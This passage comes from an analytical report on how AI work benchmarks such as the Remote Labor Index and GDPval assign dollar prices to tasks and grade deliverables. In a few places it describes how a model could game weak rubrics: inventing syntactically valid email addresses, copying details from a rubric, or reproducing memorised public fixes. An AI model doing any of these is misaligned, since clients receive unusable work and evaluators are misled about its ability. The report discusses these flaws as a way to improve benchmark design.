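where *h* marks the method with the higher cost and success rate and *l* the one with the lower. If feedback added an average of $10 to the cost of each job, it would pay off for GPT-5 on jobs worth more than $10 / 0.14, or about $71. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold would be about $87. The *V* in this formula is the value to the client, which is normally higher than the payout, so an evaluator who puts the payout in its place will reject feedback too often.

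Upwork has a commercial interest in these results. It earns money when clients hire freelancers, and the index supports the conclusion that AI agents work best with a freelancer's help. The company chose the jobs, hired the graders from its own marketplace and put the largest relative gain in its announcement. But it also published figures that make the claim easier to discount. The paper gives the absolute rates and the missing comparison, and Upwork says in its press release that such simple jobs make up less than 6% of the value of services sold on its platform.

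### Faulty prices, weak tests and public solutions

A payout can be misleading even when the record is accurate. Suppose a client offers $250 for a bug fix, nobody solves the bug, and after two increases someone fixes it for $1,000. An identical bug would be priced at $250 if a freelancer happened to solve it in the first week. The higher price partly reflects difficulty, since people declined or failed at the lower ones, but it also depends on how long the client was willing to wait and how much they could afford. If models later fail more often on expensive tasks, part of the reason may be that earlier human failures raised the price.

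Upwork excluded jobs with price changes from its index. This gives cleaner prices, though it may remove some of the hardest jobs. OpenAI mentions no such rule for SWE-Lancer in its system cards. An evaluator who wants to keep these jobs could record the original offer and the date of each increase beside the final payout.

Weak tests can make a model's earnings too high or too low. One of Upwork's sample jobs asks for the names and email addresses of marketing managers at American app companies. The rubric requires the addresses to be "syntactically valid", meaning that they have the form of an email address. A model could invent every address and still meet that requirement, although the client would have no use for them. (The same criterion does require working links to each person's LinkedIn profile, which are harder to make up.)

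Another sample job is to make a spreadsheet of all the banks listed on a certain website. Yi and colleagues gave their agents no web access, so the agents probably could not have completed it. A failure on this job reflects the lack of a tool that a freelancer would have had.

For a medical blog post, the client asked for 500 words and promised to send the topic and keywords later, but the rubric requires 621 words, a particular title about the causes of obesity and three mentions of a Dr. Lalezari. The rubric seems to describe an article that somebody had already written, though some of the details may come from the client's attachment. Yi and colleagues' procedure gives the agent the rubric along with the job, so a model could still pass by copying details from the rubric, which is not the job the client paid for.

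Yi and colleagues have not measured how often two graders would agree on the same submission, so the size of the grading error is unknown. SWE-Lancer's browser tests avoid disagreement between graders, but they can still be wrong. Inspect Evals removed three of the 198 coding tasks after finding problems with them. In the managerial tasks, more than one proposal may have been good enough, but a model that picks a workable alternative to the manager's choice earns nothing. Better code would not fix this. Because each task counts in proportion to its price, one faulty test on a $32,000 task distorts the total as much as 32 faulty tests on $1,000 tasks.

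A model may also reproduce a fix from its training data instead of working it out, because SWE-Lancer's tasks come from open-source code and the freelancers' fixes are public. OpenAI considered a related risk, that its deep research models would find hints or solutions online during the test. It saw minimal benefit from browsing, and pass rates on coding tasks were lower with browsing than without. This is some evidence that the models did not look up the answers, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized a fix would gain nothing from searching for it. A more direct check would compare a model's success on issues fixed before its training data ended with its success on later ones.

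Clients order blog posts and landing pages to publish them, so some of the finished work behind Upwork's 322 jobs is probably public, as fixes to open-source code are.

Keeping the tasks secret reduces the problem. Revelo, which publishes its own index of coding models, collected different freelance jobs from Upwork and three other sites, attached the closing price to each, and kept the jobs private until the evaluation. But the set has only 20 tasks, so each task a model passes adds five percentage points to its pass rate.

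## Collecting prices from freelancers' finished projects

Freelancers often keep copies of their finished work, so an evaluator can buy past jobs from them without access to a platform's records. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mainly this way. Scale AI says it chose freelance work partly because each project comes with a clear brief, price and deliverable. For the purchased projects, the freelancers supplied all three, so the prices depend on what they remembered and chose to report.

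### Buying finished work

Mazeika and colleagues posted a job on Upwork for each category of work they considered suitable and hired freelancers to send samples of past projects. They recruited 358 people, who sold them 550 projects for $15 to $200 each, with an average of $41. They accepted a project only if the freelancer confirmed having the right to sell it. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained in the benchmark.

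Mazeika and colleagues count 207 projects from the Upwork job posts and seven from rarer kinds of work, some of which they commissioned. They found another 33 online and asked the creators for permission to use them, how long the work took and what their labor was worth. These add up to 247, seven more than the final set. The team removed some projects in a last round of checks, which may explain the difference.

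The dataset prices each project at what the freelancer reports being paid for the original job, not at the average of $41 that the benchmark team paid for a copy of the files. Suppose the freelancer who fixed the café's booking form for $150 sells the team a copy of her files for $41. She can accept so little because she has already done the work and keeps the owner's $150. The benchmark should price the repair at $150 because a model has to do the repair itself. However, the team knows about the $150 only from her report, whereas it paid the $41 itself. In total, the team spent about $22,500 on 550 samples, and the 240 projects it kept have a reported total price of $143,991.

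### What a project contains

Each project has a brief, input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. One project requires three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment. The inputs are a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and the deliverable includes drawings, rendered images and 3D files. A much smaller project is for two Halloween advertisements for Facebook, made from photographs of food.

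Mazeika and colleagues rewrote the briefs in a standard format but kept the clients' wording where they could. They replaced company names and logos, blurred clients' faces and converted files that their viewing software could not open. They published ten projects and kept the other 230 private.

Some professionals' deliverables include features that the team left out of the brief. The team tells evaluators to ignore these extras but does not describe lowering the price to match. If a client paid $500 for a logo and an animated version of it, and the brief asks only for the logo, the recorded price would still be $500. This probably affects few projects, because fewer than 20 have any special notes for evaluators.

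### What the price field records

Mazeika and colleagues accept either a payout or the professional's own estimate of a fair price as a project's cost. The estimate is closer to an asking price, because no client had to agree to it. The team states that clients paid for most of the projects but does not say how many prices are payouts and how many are estimates. If all 33 projects found online have estimated prices, those projects alone make up about 14% of the set. If each price were labeled, other researchers could recalculate the total from payouts alone.

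Even a real payout can be ambiguous, because a freelancer may report it before or after the platform's fee. Freelancers who don't remember the exact amount may give a range, and the team uses its midpoint, so a range of $100 to $1,000 becomes $550. The geometric mean, which suits prices that differ by large multiples, would be $316. Many freelancers also rounded their figures.

Prices are available for 95% of the projects, or about 228, and completion times for 84%, or about 202. The remaining 5% have neither, so every project with a time also has a price. The same person usually reported both, and someone who remembered only the price could have estimated the hours from it. The 12 or so projects without a price still count toward the automation rate, but completing one adds nothing to the benchmark's dollar total.

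The mean price is $632.60 and the median is $200. The mean completion time is 28.9 hours and the median is 11.5 hours. A few very large projects pull the means above the medians. The most expensive project costs $22,500, which is 16% of the benchmark's total price.

The freelancers' work histories provide a rough check on the reported prices. On average, the 358 recruits had earned $23,364 on Upwork from 89 jobs and 2,341 hours of work, or about $262 and 26 hours per job. The benchmark's projects are similar in length but cost more than twice as much, at about $22 per hour instead of $10. Even without the most expensive project, their mean price would be about $535, still more than twice the freelancers' average.

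The gap may exist because the freelancers sent in their best-paid work or reported prices that were too high, or because the professionals' fair prices were more than clients would pay. The freelancers' histories also include early jobs at beginners' rates, and some recruits may have no project in the final set. The team could have tested the prices more directly, because it collected the hours and earnings for 275 completed jobs from a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. It reports that the average completion time matched the benchmark's, but not whether the average cost did.

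Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so they conclude that the recorded costs probably understate the work's current value. Most projects with known completion dates are from the past five years. With inflation at 3% a year, $200 five years ago would be about $232 today. The recorded costs may not understate the value of every service, because the going rate for a logo or a voice-over could have fallen while other prices rose.

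### How evaluators judge the work

Evaluators read the brief and compare the AI's work with the professional's. They give the AI a 1 if a reasonable client would reject its work, a 2 if a client would accept it and it is as good as the professional's, and a 3 if it is better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects with a 2 or a 3. Three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides, although two are enough if they agree.

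Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics like those in Upwork's benchmarks, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The evaluators therefore judge the work as a whole. If the professional's version has a minor flaw, they don't penalize the AI for a similar one.

Evaluators were asked to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison and took 11.4 minutes on average. That is long enough to notice that a video runs for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but a hidden error in a building plan would be easier to miss. For the first results, the team therefore checked every deliverable the evaluators had accepted. Two of the authors also judged AI deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample this small, the rate of wrong rejections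 could still be as high as 5.8%, which is more than the best agent's score at the time, 2.5%.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they rejected almost everything, which makes high agreement likely by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. If they each accepted a random 40%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so a new measurement on recent models would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI deliverables improve.

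Because so few projects succeeded, evaluators also compared AI deliverables with each other. The team converted these comparisons into Elo scores, a chess rating in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. With the professionals' score set at 1,000, the best AI agent, Manus, scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. These scores can show progress from one model to another even when both fail nearly every project.

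### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. The few successes across all the agents included sound effects, logos, advertisements and interactive charts. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete. Files that were corrupt or in the wrong format were also common.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, shows that scores rose slowly at first. The Center for AI Safety published much higher new results in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report listing the leaderboard's top five models that day.

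| Results | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini Argon | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
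| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column gives the whole number of projects closest to each published rate. The rates fit a total of 240 projects, although Mazeika and colleagues and Scale Labs both describe the 230 private projects as the set used for scoring. The ten public projects therefore seem to count toward the rates, and a model could have seen them in training. That can't explain much of the increase, because even if Fable 5.2 passed all ten only by having seen them, it still completed 89 of the 230 private projects, or 38.7%.

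Fable 5 has two published scores, 16.1% and a later 15.8%. The first appears in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later score would fit three successes among those 22.

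Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, six successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, and 99 successes with about 35% to 48%. The increase over the year is therefore much too large to be sampling error, but the difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could be, since it is only one project.

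According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is consistent with this, at about four doublings. But the rate depends heavily on the top model, and with the runner-up's 21.3% as the endpoint, the doubling time is about four months. The trend also has to end soon, because at the claimed pace the score would reach 100% in less than four months.

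OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a week after the November leaderboard. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives no Remote Labor Index score. It reports results from other benchmarks, and OpenAI claims a lead over Fable 5.2 on some of them.

### Changes to the agents' software, time and budgets

The models in October 2025 and July 2026 attempted the projects under very different conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the July results, describes a new setup with more time, money and software:

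| Condition | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | OpenHands, Scale AI's computer-use program, or the developer's own agent | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with an added tool for operating graphical programs |
| Time limit | One hour by default in Scale AI's program | 24 hours per project |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Applications and hardware | A remote Linux computer for Scale AI's program | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when needed |
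| Review of the work | No separate reviewer | A second AI agent criticizes the deliverable |

Raising the budget alone would probably not have helped the earlier agents much. They spent an average of $2.34 per project, and none reached the $30 limit. They stopped because they considered the work finished or ran out of time.

To keep the model working, the reviewing agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists problems. The model then revises the deliverable until the reviewer accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improves results but doesn't say by how much. The July results don't include an older model's score in the new setup, which would help separate the effect of better models from that of the setup itself.

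There is some evidence that the software alone can matter. In October 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through text commands and two when it operated a computer's graphical interface, but a difference of two projects could easily be due to chance.

The July results are easier to compare. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same budget and similar tools. Fable 5 had three times the budget because its developer charges more per token. The Center for AI Safety set both limits so that most projects could finish without reaching them, so most of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is probably due to the models. For November, Welingelichte Kringen mentions the 24-hour limit and a budget for each project but not the size of that budget.

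The scores record the best result the evaluators had obtained by each date, but they can't show how much the models themselves improved between October 2025 and November 2026. Someone who reads only the leaderboard could also miss the change in budget, because in July its description of the method still gave the old $30 limit beside the new scores.

### Replacing the evaluators with an AI judge

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the agent's threshold for acceptance on four earlier models, so that its average acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then applied the same threshold to two newer models:

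| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and the human evaluators accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong by the human standard. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, so it may be useful for a quick comparison. But it almost erased the gap the humans found between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

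The apartment project shows how an AI judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, which it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and current AI agents are poor at operating such software. Older models' failures were often obvious without this inspection, so a threshold that worked for them was too lenient for deliverables that looked finished.

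The reviewing agent in the July setup may have the same weakness. If it can't tell that a picture doesn't match the 3D model, it will approve the deliverable and the first agent will stop revising. A human evaluator could then reject the project even though there was time and money left to revise it.

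## Pricing tasks by expert-estimated hours and occupational wages

The Remote Labor Index can price logos and floor plans because people hire freelancers to make them. A concierge's manual for taking reservations, or a government clerk's reply to a question about a savings plan, is rarely sold on its own. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval to include this kind of work, so they had to decide whose work to include and then calculate prices for it.

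### Choosing the occupations

The team selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024 and together made up about 76% of it. Within each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Retail trade supplied only four, so the set has 44 occupations instead of 45.

Total wages are the number of people in an occupation multiplied by their average annual pay, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' national survey for May 2024. An occupation with a million workers who earn an average of $50,000 has total wages of $50 billion, while one with 50,000 workers who earn an average of $200,000 has $10 billion. The rule therefore favors large, well-paid occupations, and a small specialist profession is unlikely to be included.

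To decide which occupations are mainly digital, the team used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates how frequent, important and relevant each one is. The team scaled the three ratings and averaged them to get a weight for each task. GPT-4o then labeled every task as either manual or digital:

digital score = total weight of the digital tasks / total weight of all tasks

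An occupation needed a score of about 0.60 to qualify, and the label on a single task could decide whether it did. Counter and rental clerks, for example, qualified with 0.64. GPT-4o gave the manual label to greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent, but gave the digital label to advising customers on the use and care of merchandise. If it had also labeled the advising task manual, the clerks would have scored 0.57 and would not have qualified.

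The instructions to GPT-4o defined digital tasks as "primarily digital/knowledge work", so a task that consists of thinking or talking could count as digital even at a patient's bedside. This may explain why registered nurses scored as high as 0.81.

### Why the tasks are not a sample of GDP

The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of them, whatever their size. Adding up the pay that Patwardhan and colleagues list for each occupation gives a picture of how far the tasks are from being proportional to anything in the economy:

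| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total pay of the chosen occupations | Share of that pay | Share of GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | 19.6% | 11.4% |
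| Finance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19.5% | 9.1% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 1.2% | 11.4% |

General and operations managers collectively earn $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion, but each occupation has 30 tasks. Choosing five occupations per sector also means that some small occupations are included while larger ones in other sectors are not. In professional services, the fifth occupation, project management specialists, earns a total of $109 billion, so an occupation in that sector with $100 billion in total pay would have been excluded, even though concierges were included.

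The sector labels are also imprecise. The team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers, and counted all of the occupation's national pay there. General and operations managers make up 82% of the pay listed under retail trade, but that amount includes the pay of managers in hospitals and factories.

The $3 trillion in wages covers all the work done in these occupations, including the physical part of a nurse's job. GDP includes profits and rents as well as wages. So a GDPval task represents an occupation important enough to be included, but it does not correspond to a fixed share of GDP.

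Coverage within the occupations is also uneven. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, five per occupation, involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, such as processing information, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 more detailed occupational tasks that the team counted.

### Writing and checking a task

The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. About one applicant in ten passed the screening, which included an interview, a background check and a quiz. Most of those selected lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour.

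Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual on how to book stays for incoming members. The expert supplied a document with the steps and another with screenshots, and asked for a PDF that colleagues could print.

An AI model screened every draft and flagged problems such as a request that looked like five minutes of work. Human reviewers then took over:

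1. A generalist checked that the draft followed the project's rules.
2. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that the task was typical and that a colleague could do it with the files provided.
3. Another expert worked with the writer on revisions until the task was good enough.

Each task went through at least three human reviews, with an average of five. Screening out trivial requests probably raises the average price, because real working days include many five-minute tasks.

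The hours come from the same process. Each task's writer reported how long it takes in real life when submitting it, and several reviewers from the occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. The times are reported rather than measured, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that they could be too high or too low. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, write that the team had experts complete the tasks to estimate the times. This description makes the figures sound more reliable than they are.

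### From hours to dollars

The price of a task is its hours multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, taken from the same national survey. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the hours as the "average estimated completion time" in the October 2025 version of their paper, and as the time reported by the expert who wrote the task in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The summary statistics for the prices are the same in both versions.

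The most expensive task can serve as an example, although the paper does not identify it. The longest task in the set takes 605 hours and the highest price is $32,028.70. Dividing one by the other gives exactly $52.94. An unrelated price would divide by 605 into a whole number of cents only about once in 605 times, so the two figures almost certainly belong to the same task. The calculation was then:

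605 hours × $52.94 an hour = $32,028.70

If the writer had estimated 400 hours, the price of the same task would have been $21,176. The wage is a national median, so the price doesn't depend on whether the employer is in Manhattan or rural Kansas. The calculation multiplies hours estimated by an expert with perhaps 14 years of experience by the wage of someone in the middle of the occupation.

The prices are spread very unevenly:

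| | Hours, all 1,320 tasks | Price, all 1,320 tasks | Hours, 220 public tasks | Price, 220 public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | $8.53 | 0.5 | $12.59 |
| A quarter are at or below | 2 | $70.70 | 2.38 | $93.72 |
| Median | 4 | $147.31 | 5 | $174.81 |
| A quarter are at or above | 8 | $354.12 | 10 | $386.03 |
| Highest | 605 | $32,028.70 | 100 | $4,114.20 |
| Mean | 8.63 | $391.44 | 9.49 | $398.46 |

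More than three quarters of the tasks cost less than the mean of $391.44, so the median of $147.31 is a better guide to a typical task. The mean also weights the 44 occupations equally, because each has the same number of tasks. If GDPval had included more tasks for managers and nurses than for concierges, in line with their numbers in the workforce, the mean would be different.

The tasks are worth about $517,000 in total. The 605-hour task accounts for 6.2% of this, and without it the mean price would fall to about $367. Its price is based on one expert's estimate, yet it adds more to the total than 200 median-priced tasks would.

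The quartiles of the estimated hours are 2, 4 and 8, which correspond to a quarter, half and all of a working day. The experts may have estimated in parts of a day, and any rounding in the hours also affects the prices.

Wages make some tasks rank differently by price than by time. In the public subset, dividing the highest price by the longest time, 100 hours, gives $41.142 an hour, which is not a whole number of cents. The most expensive public task is therefore probably shorter than 100 hours and from an occupation that pays more than $41 an hour.

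### Two averages for the same 220 tasks

The October 2025 paper gives two different averages for the time and price of the 220 tasks in its public subset. The appendix on speed and cost gives 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) and $361, while the appendix with the summary statistics gives 9.49 hours and $398.46. Both describe the price as hours multiplied by the occupation's median wage.

| | Speed and cost appendix | Summary statistics | Difference |
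|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 6.73 hours | 9.49 hours | 41% |
| Average price | $361 | $398.46 | 10% |
| Average price divided by average time | $53.61 an hour | $41.99 an hour | −22% |

A single conversion error can't produce this pattern, because scaling all the hours by the same factor would scale the prices by that factor too and leave the price per hour the same in both columns. The two calculations must differ in some other way, such as the tasks they include, the hours they use for some tasks or the wages they apply.

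The discrepancy dates from the first release by Patwardhan and colleagues in September 2025. In the ICLR version, they corrected other slips, such as changing the description of a 47.6% score from just over half to just under half, but they still give both pairs of averages without explanation. A list of the hours, wage and price for each of the 220 tasks would resolve the discrepancy.

Until then, the choice between the two affects how people describe the benchmark. The paper's introduction gives an average of seven hours per task, and Brand and Burnham repeat this. Seven hours is close to the lower figure for the public subset, whereas the summary statistics give 8.63 hours for the full set. The paper's estimates of how much time and money a model could save also start from the lower pair. It is reasonable to give the average price of the public tasks as $361 to $398, a fairly narrow range,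 but the hours are much less certain.

### Grading and scores

GDPval's main score weights every task equally, regardless of price. Experts from the relevant occupation compare unlabeled deliverables from a model and a human expert, and pick the better one or call it a tie. For the first results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work.

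The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Picking winners by coin toss would produce 50% agreement.

In September 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, and experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human ones. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues also report roughly 74% for the top model against industry experts in their ICLR poster. This score predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

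Because ties count in the model's favor, 50% is not quite the point at which model and expert are equal. If they were evenly matched and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43%, and the model's score would be 57%. Counting each tie as half a win, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67%, which is still well above parity. (Scores were higher on short tasks, and GPT-5 did worse when the team cut details from the requests.)

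Human grading on this scale is expensive, and other evaluators have replaced the experts with AI judges. OpenAI offers an automated grader based on GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models, in line with earlier findings that models tend to favor their own work.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a successor, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lets models browse the web and run commands, then compares their deliverables in pairs and converts the results to Elo scores. Brand and Burnham note that the first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge and included no human deliverables. In June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company switched to a rotating panel of three AI judges and set the level of human experts at about 1,000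 points. Version 2.1 also uses a panel of judges but, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points.

Each change of scale makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. An Elo score also doesn't measure the share of tasks completed, so an evaluator can't combine it with GDPval's prices to get a dollar total. To calculate that total, they would need to know how the model's work compared with the human deliverable on each task.

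### Other ways to get the hours and the rate

Evaluators can find out how many hours professional tasks take by having experts complete them, rather than relying on the tasks' writers. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts completed some of them, and Brand and Burnham give the average time as two hours. For the tasks the experts tried, this is better evidence than a report from memory, but Mercor has to assume that the rest are similar.

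OmegaUse-OfficeVal includes measured hours for every task, and the Remote Labor Index includes reported hours for most, but neither multiplies the hours by a wage to set prices. An error in the hours therefore doesn't necessarily affect the price.

Brand and Burnham suggest that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which they put at $600. That implies a rate above $300 an hour. At $52.94 an hour, the wage used to price GDPval's most expensive task, the same two hours would cost $106, so the choice of rate alone changes the price almost sixfold.

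## Estimating effort when nobody timed the work

The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks estimated their hours from experience instead of timing the work. Software companies have a harder problem, because they must predict the hours to give clients a price before anyone has written the program. They later learn how long the work took, which evaluators often don't, and researchers have used their records to measure how far off the predictions were.

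### From functions to dollars

Some methods start from the size of the program. Function points measure size by what the program does for its users, so an estimator can count them from the requirements alone. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives four steps: count the functions of each type, rate each function's complexity as low, average or high, multiply by the weight for that rating, and add up the results.

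Suppose the café owner now has several branches and wants a complete booking system. If every function has average complexity, the count might look like this:

| Type of function | Count | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal files, such as the list of reservations | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Files shared with other systems | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Inputs, such as the booking form | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Outputs, such as a daily seating plan | 7 | 5 | 35 |
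| Inquiries, such as a search for free tables | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | | 189 |

The ratings depend on the estimator's judgment. The total would be 140 points if they rated every function low and 279 if they rated them all high. The manual also has a table that converts points to lines of code. At 53 lines of Java per point, the booking system needs about 10,000 lines.

COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, turns lines of code into effort. Barry Boehm published it in 1981. According to teaching slides from UCC, a university in Cork, the basic version is a regression on 63 projects at the company TRW:

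effort = *a* × KLOC^*b*

Effort is in person-months, KLOC is thousands of lines of code, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the kind of project. For small to medium projects of a familiar kind, which Boehm called organic, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05. Because *b* is slightly above 1, doubling the size of a program slightly more than doubles the effort. For the booking system:

2.4 × 10^1.05 = 2.4 × 11.22 = 26.9 person-months

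The last step is to multiply by the cost of labor, which the evaluator has to supply. At 152 working hours per person-month, 26.9 person-months is about 4,090 hours. That comes to $246,000 at $60 an hour, or $102,000 at $25 an hour.

The effort figure is very uncertain. It implies 371 lines of code per person-month, but the UCC slides give a range of 20 to 1,250, so the booking system could take anywhere from 8 to 500 person-months. The estimate also depends on the programming language. The manual's table lists 128 lines of C per function point, and at that ratio the same system would take 68 person-months.

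Updating the model also changes the estimated price. COCOMO II, which the USC center fitted to 161 projects, has a constant of 2.94 and an exponent that varies with the project. With the manual's exponent of 1.15 for an average large project, 10,000 lines would take 41.5 person-months and cost $379,000 at $60 an hour. The center advises users to recalculate at least the constant from their own past projects.

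### Analogy and group estimates

*State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, a 2014 survey and literature review, found that nine out of ten companies based their estimates on human judgment rather than formulas. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports that 83% of estimators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory relied mainly on informal analogy.

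To estimate by analogy, an estimator finds a finished job similar to the new one, looks up its hours and adjusts for the differences. If moving a catalog of 400 products took 20 hours, moving 600 products should take about 30. The method needs records of past jobs and someone who can tell which ones are comparable. In one experiment in Jørgensen's review, 25 students estimated 19 projects, and the most accurate estimates came from analogies that people had selected and then scaled by size. But some estimators compare the new job only with the most similar past job, which can bias the result.

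Group methods combine several people's estimates. In Wideband Delphi, each expert reads the description and estimates the hours alone. A coordinator shows the group all the figures, the experts discuss the differences, and everyone estimates again until the figures are close. Planning poker is a faster version in which everyone chooses a numbered card and reveals it at the same time. The people with the highest and lowest numbers explain why before the next round.

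The group still needs a rule for turning several figures into one. *Identifying the Importance of Software Reuse in COCOMO81, COCOMOII* (2009) gives this formula for the Delphi method:

estimate = (lowest + 4 × average + highest) / 6

If five experts estimate 20, 30, 35, 40 and 100 hours, the median is 35, the average is 45 and the formula gives 50. The 100-hour estimate puts the formula's result 15 hours above the median, so it is worth finding out whether that expert noticed a real difficulty or misread the task.

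### How accurate the estimates are

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60% to 80% of software projects exceeded their estimated effort or schedule, with an average overrun of 30% to 40%. The Standish Group, a consultancy, had reported an average cost overrun of 89%. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found average effort overruns of 67% in projects for public clients and 21% in those for private clients.

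Part of this error comes from the winner's curse, which arises here from choosing the lowest bidder. An evaluator who asks experts to estimate hours isn't doing that, so adding 30% to every estimate could overcorrect.

Formal models have not been clearly more accurate than experts. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared the two. The average expert was more accurate than the average model in ten studies and less accurate in six. In the 12 studies that reported comparable errors, the average error, weighted by number of observations, was 99% of actual effort for experts and 107% for models. A few large laboratory studies, which gave estimators little information, raised both averages. The six studies of real projects were evenly split between favoring experts and favoring models, with no large differences.

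Effort-estimation models tended to do better against experts when they used local data. Leaving aside studies with mixed results, models with general-purpose constants were less accurate than the average expert in four studies and more accurate in one. Models built from the organization's own past projects, or very similar ones, were more accurate than the average expert in four studies and less accurate in two.

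*Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) defends formal models and argues that expert estimation is far slower. An analyst can rerun a model many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the estimate varies, while asking several teams of experts takes much more work. The paper also points out that expert judgment isn't the best method just because it is common. These arguments are compatible with Jørgensen's results, which don't clearly favor either method.

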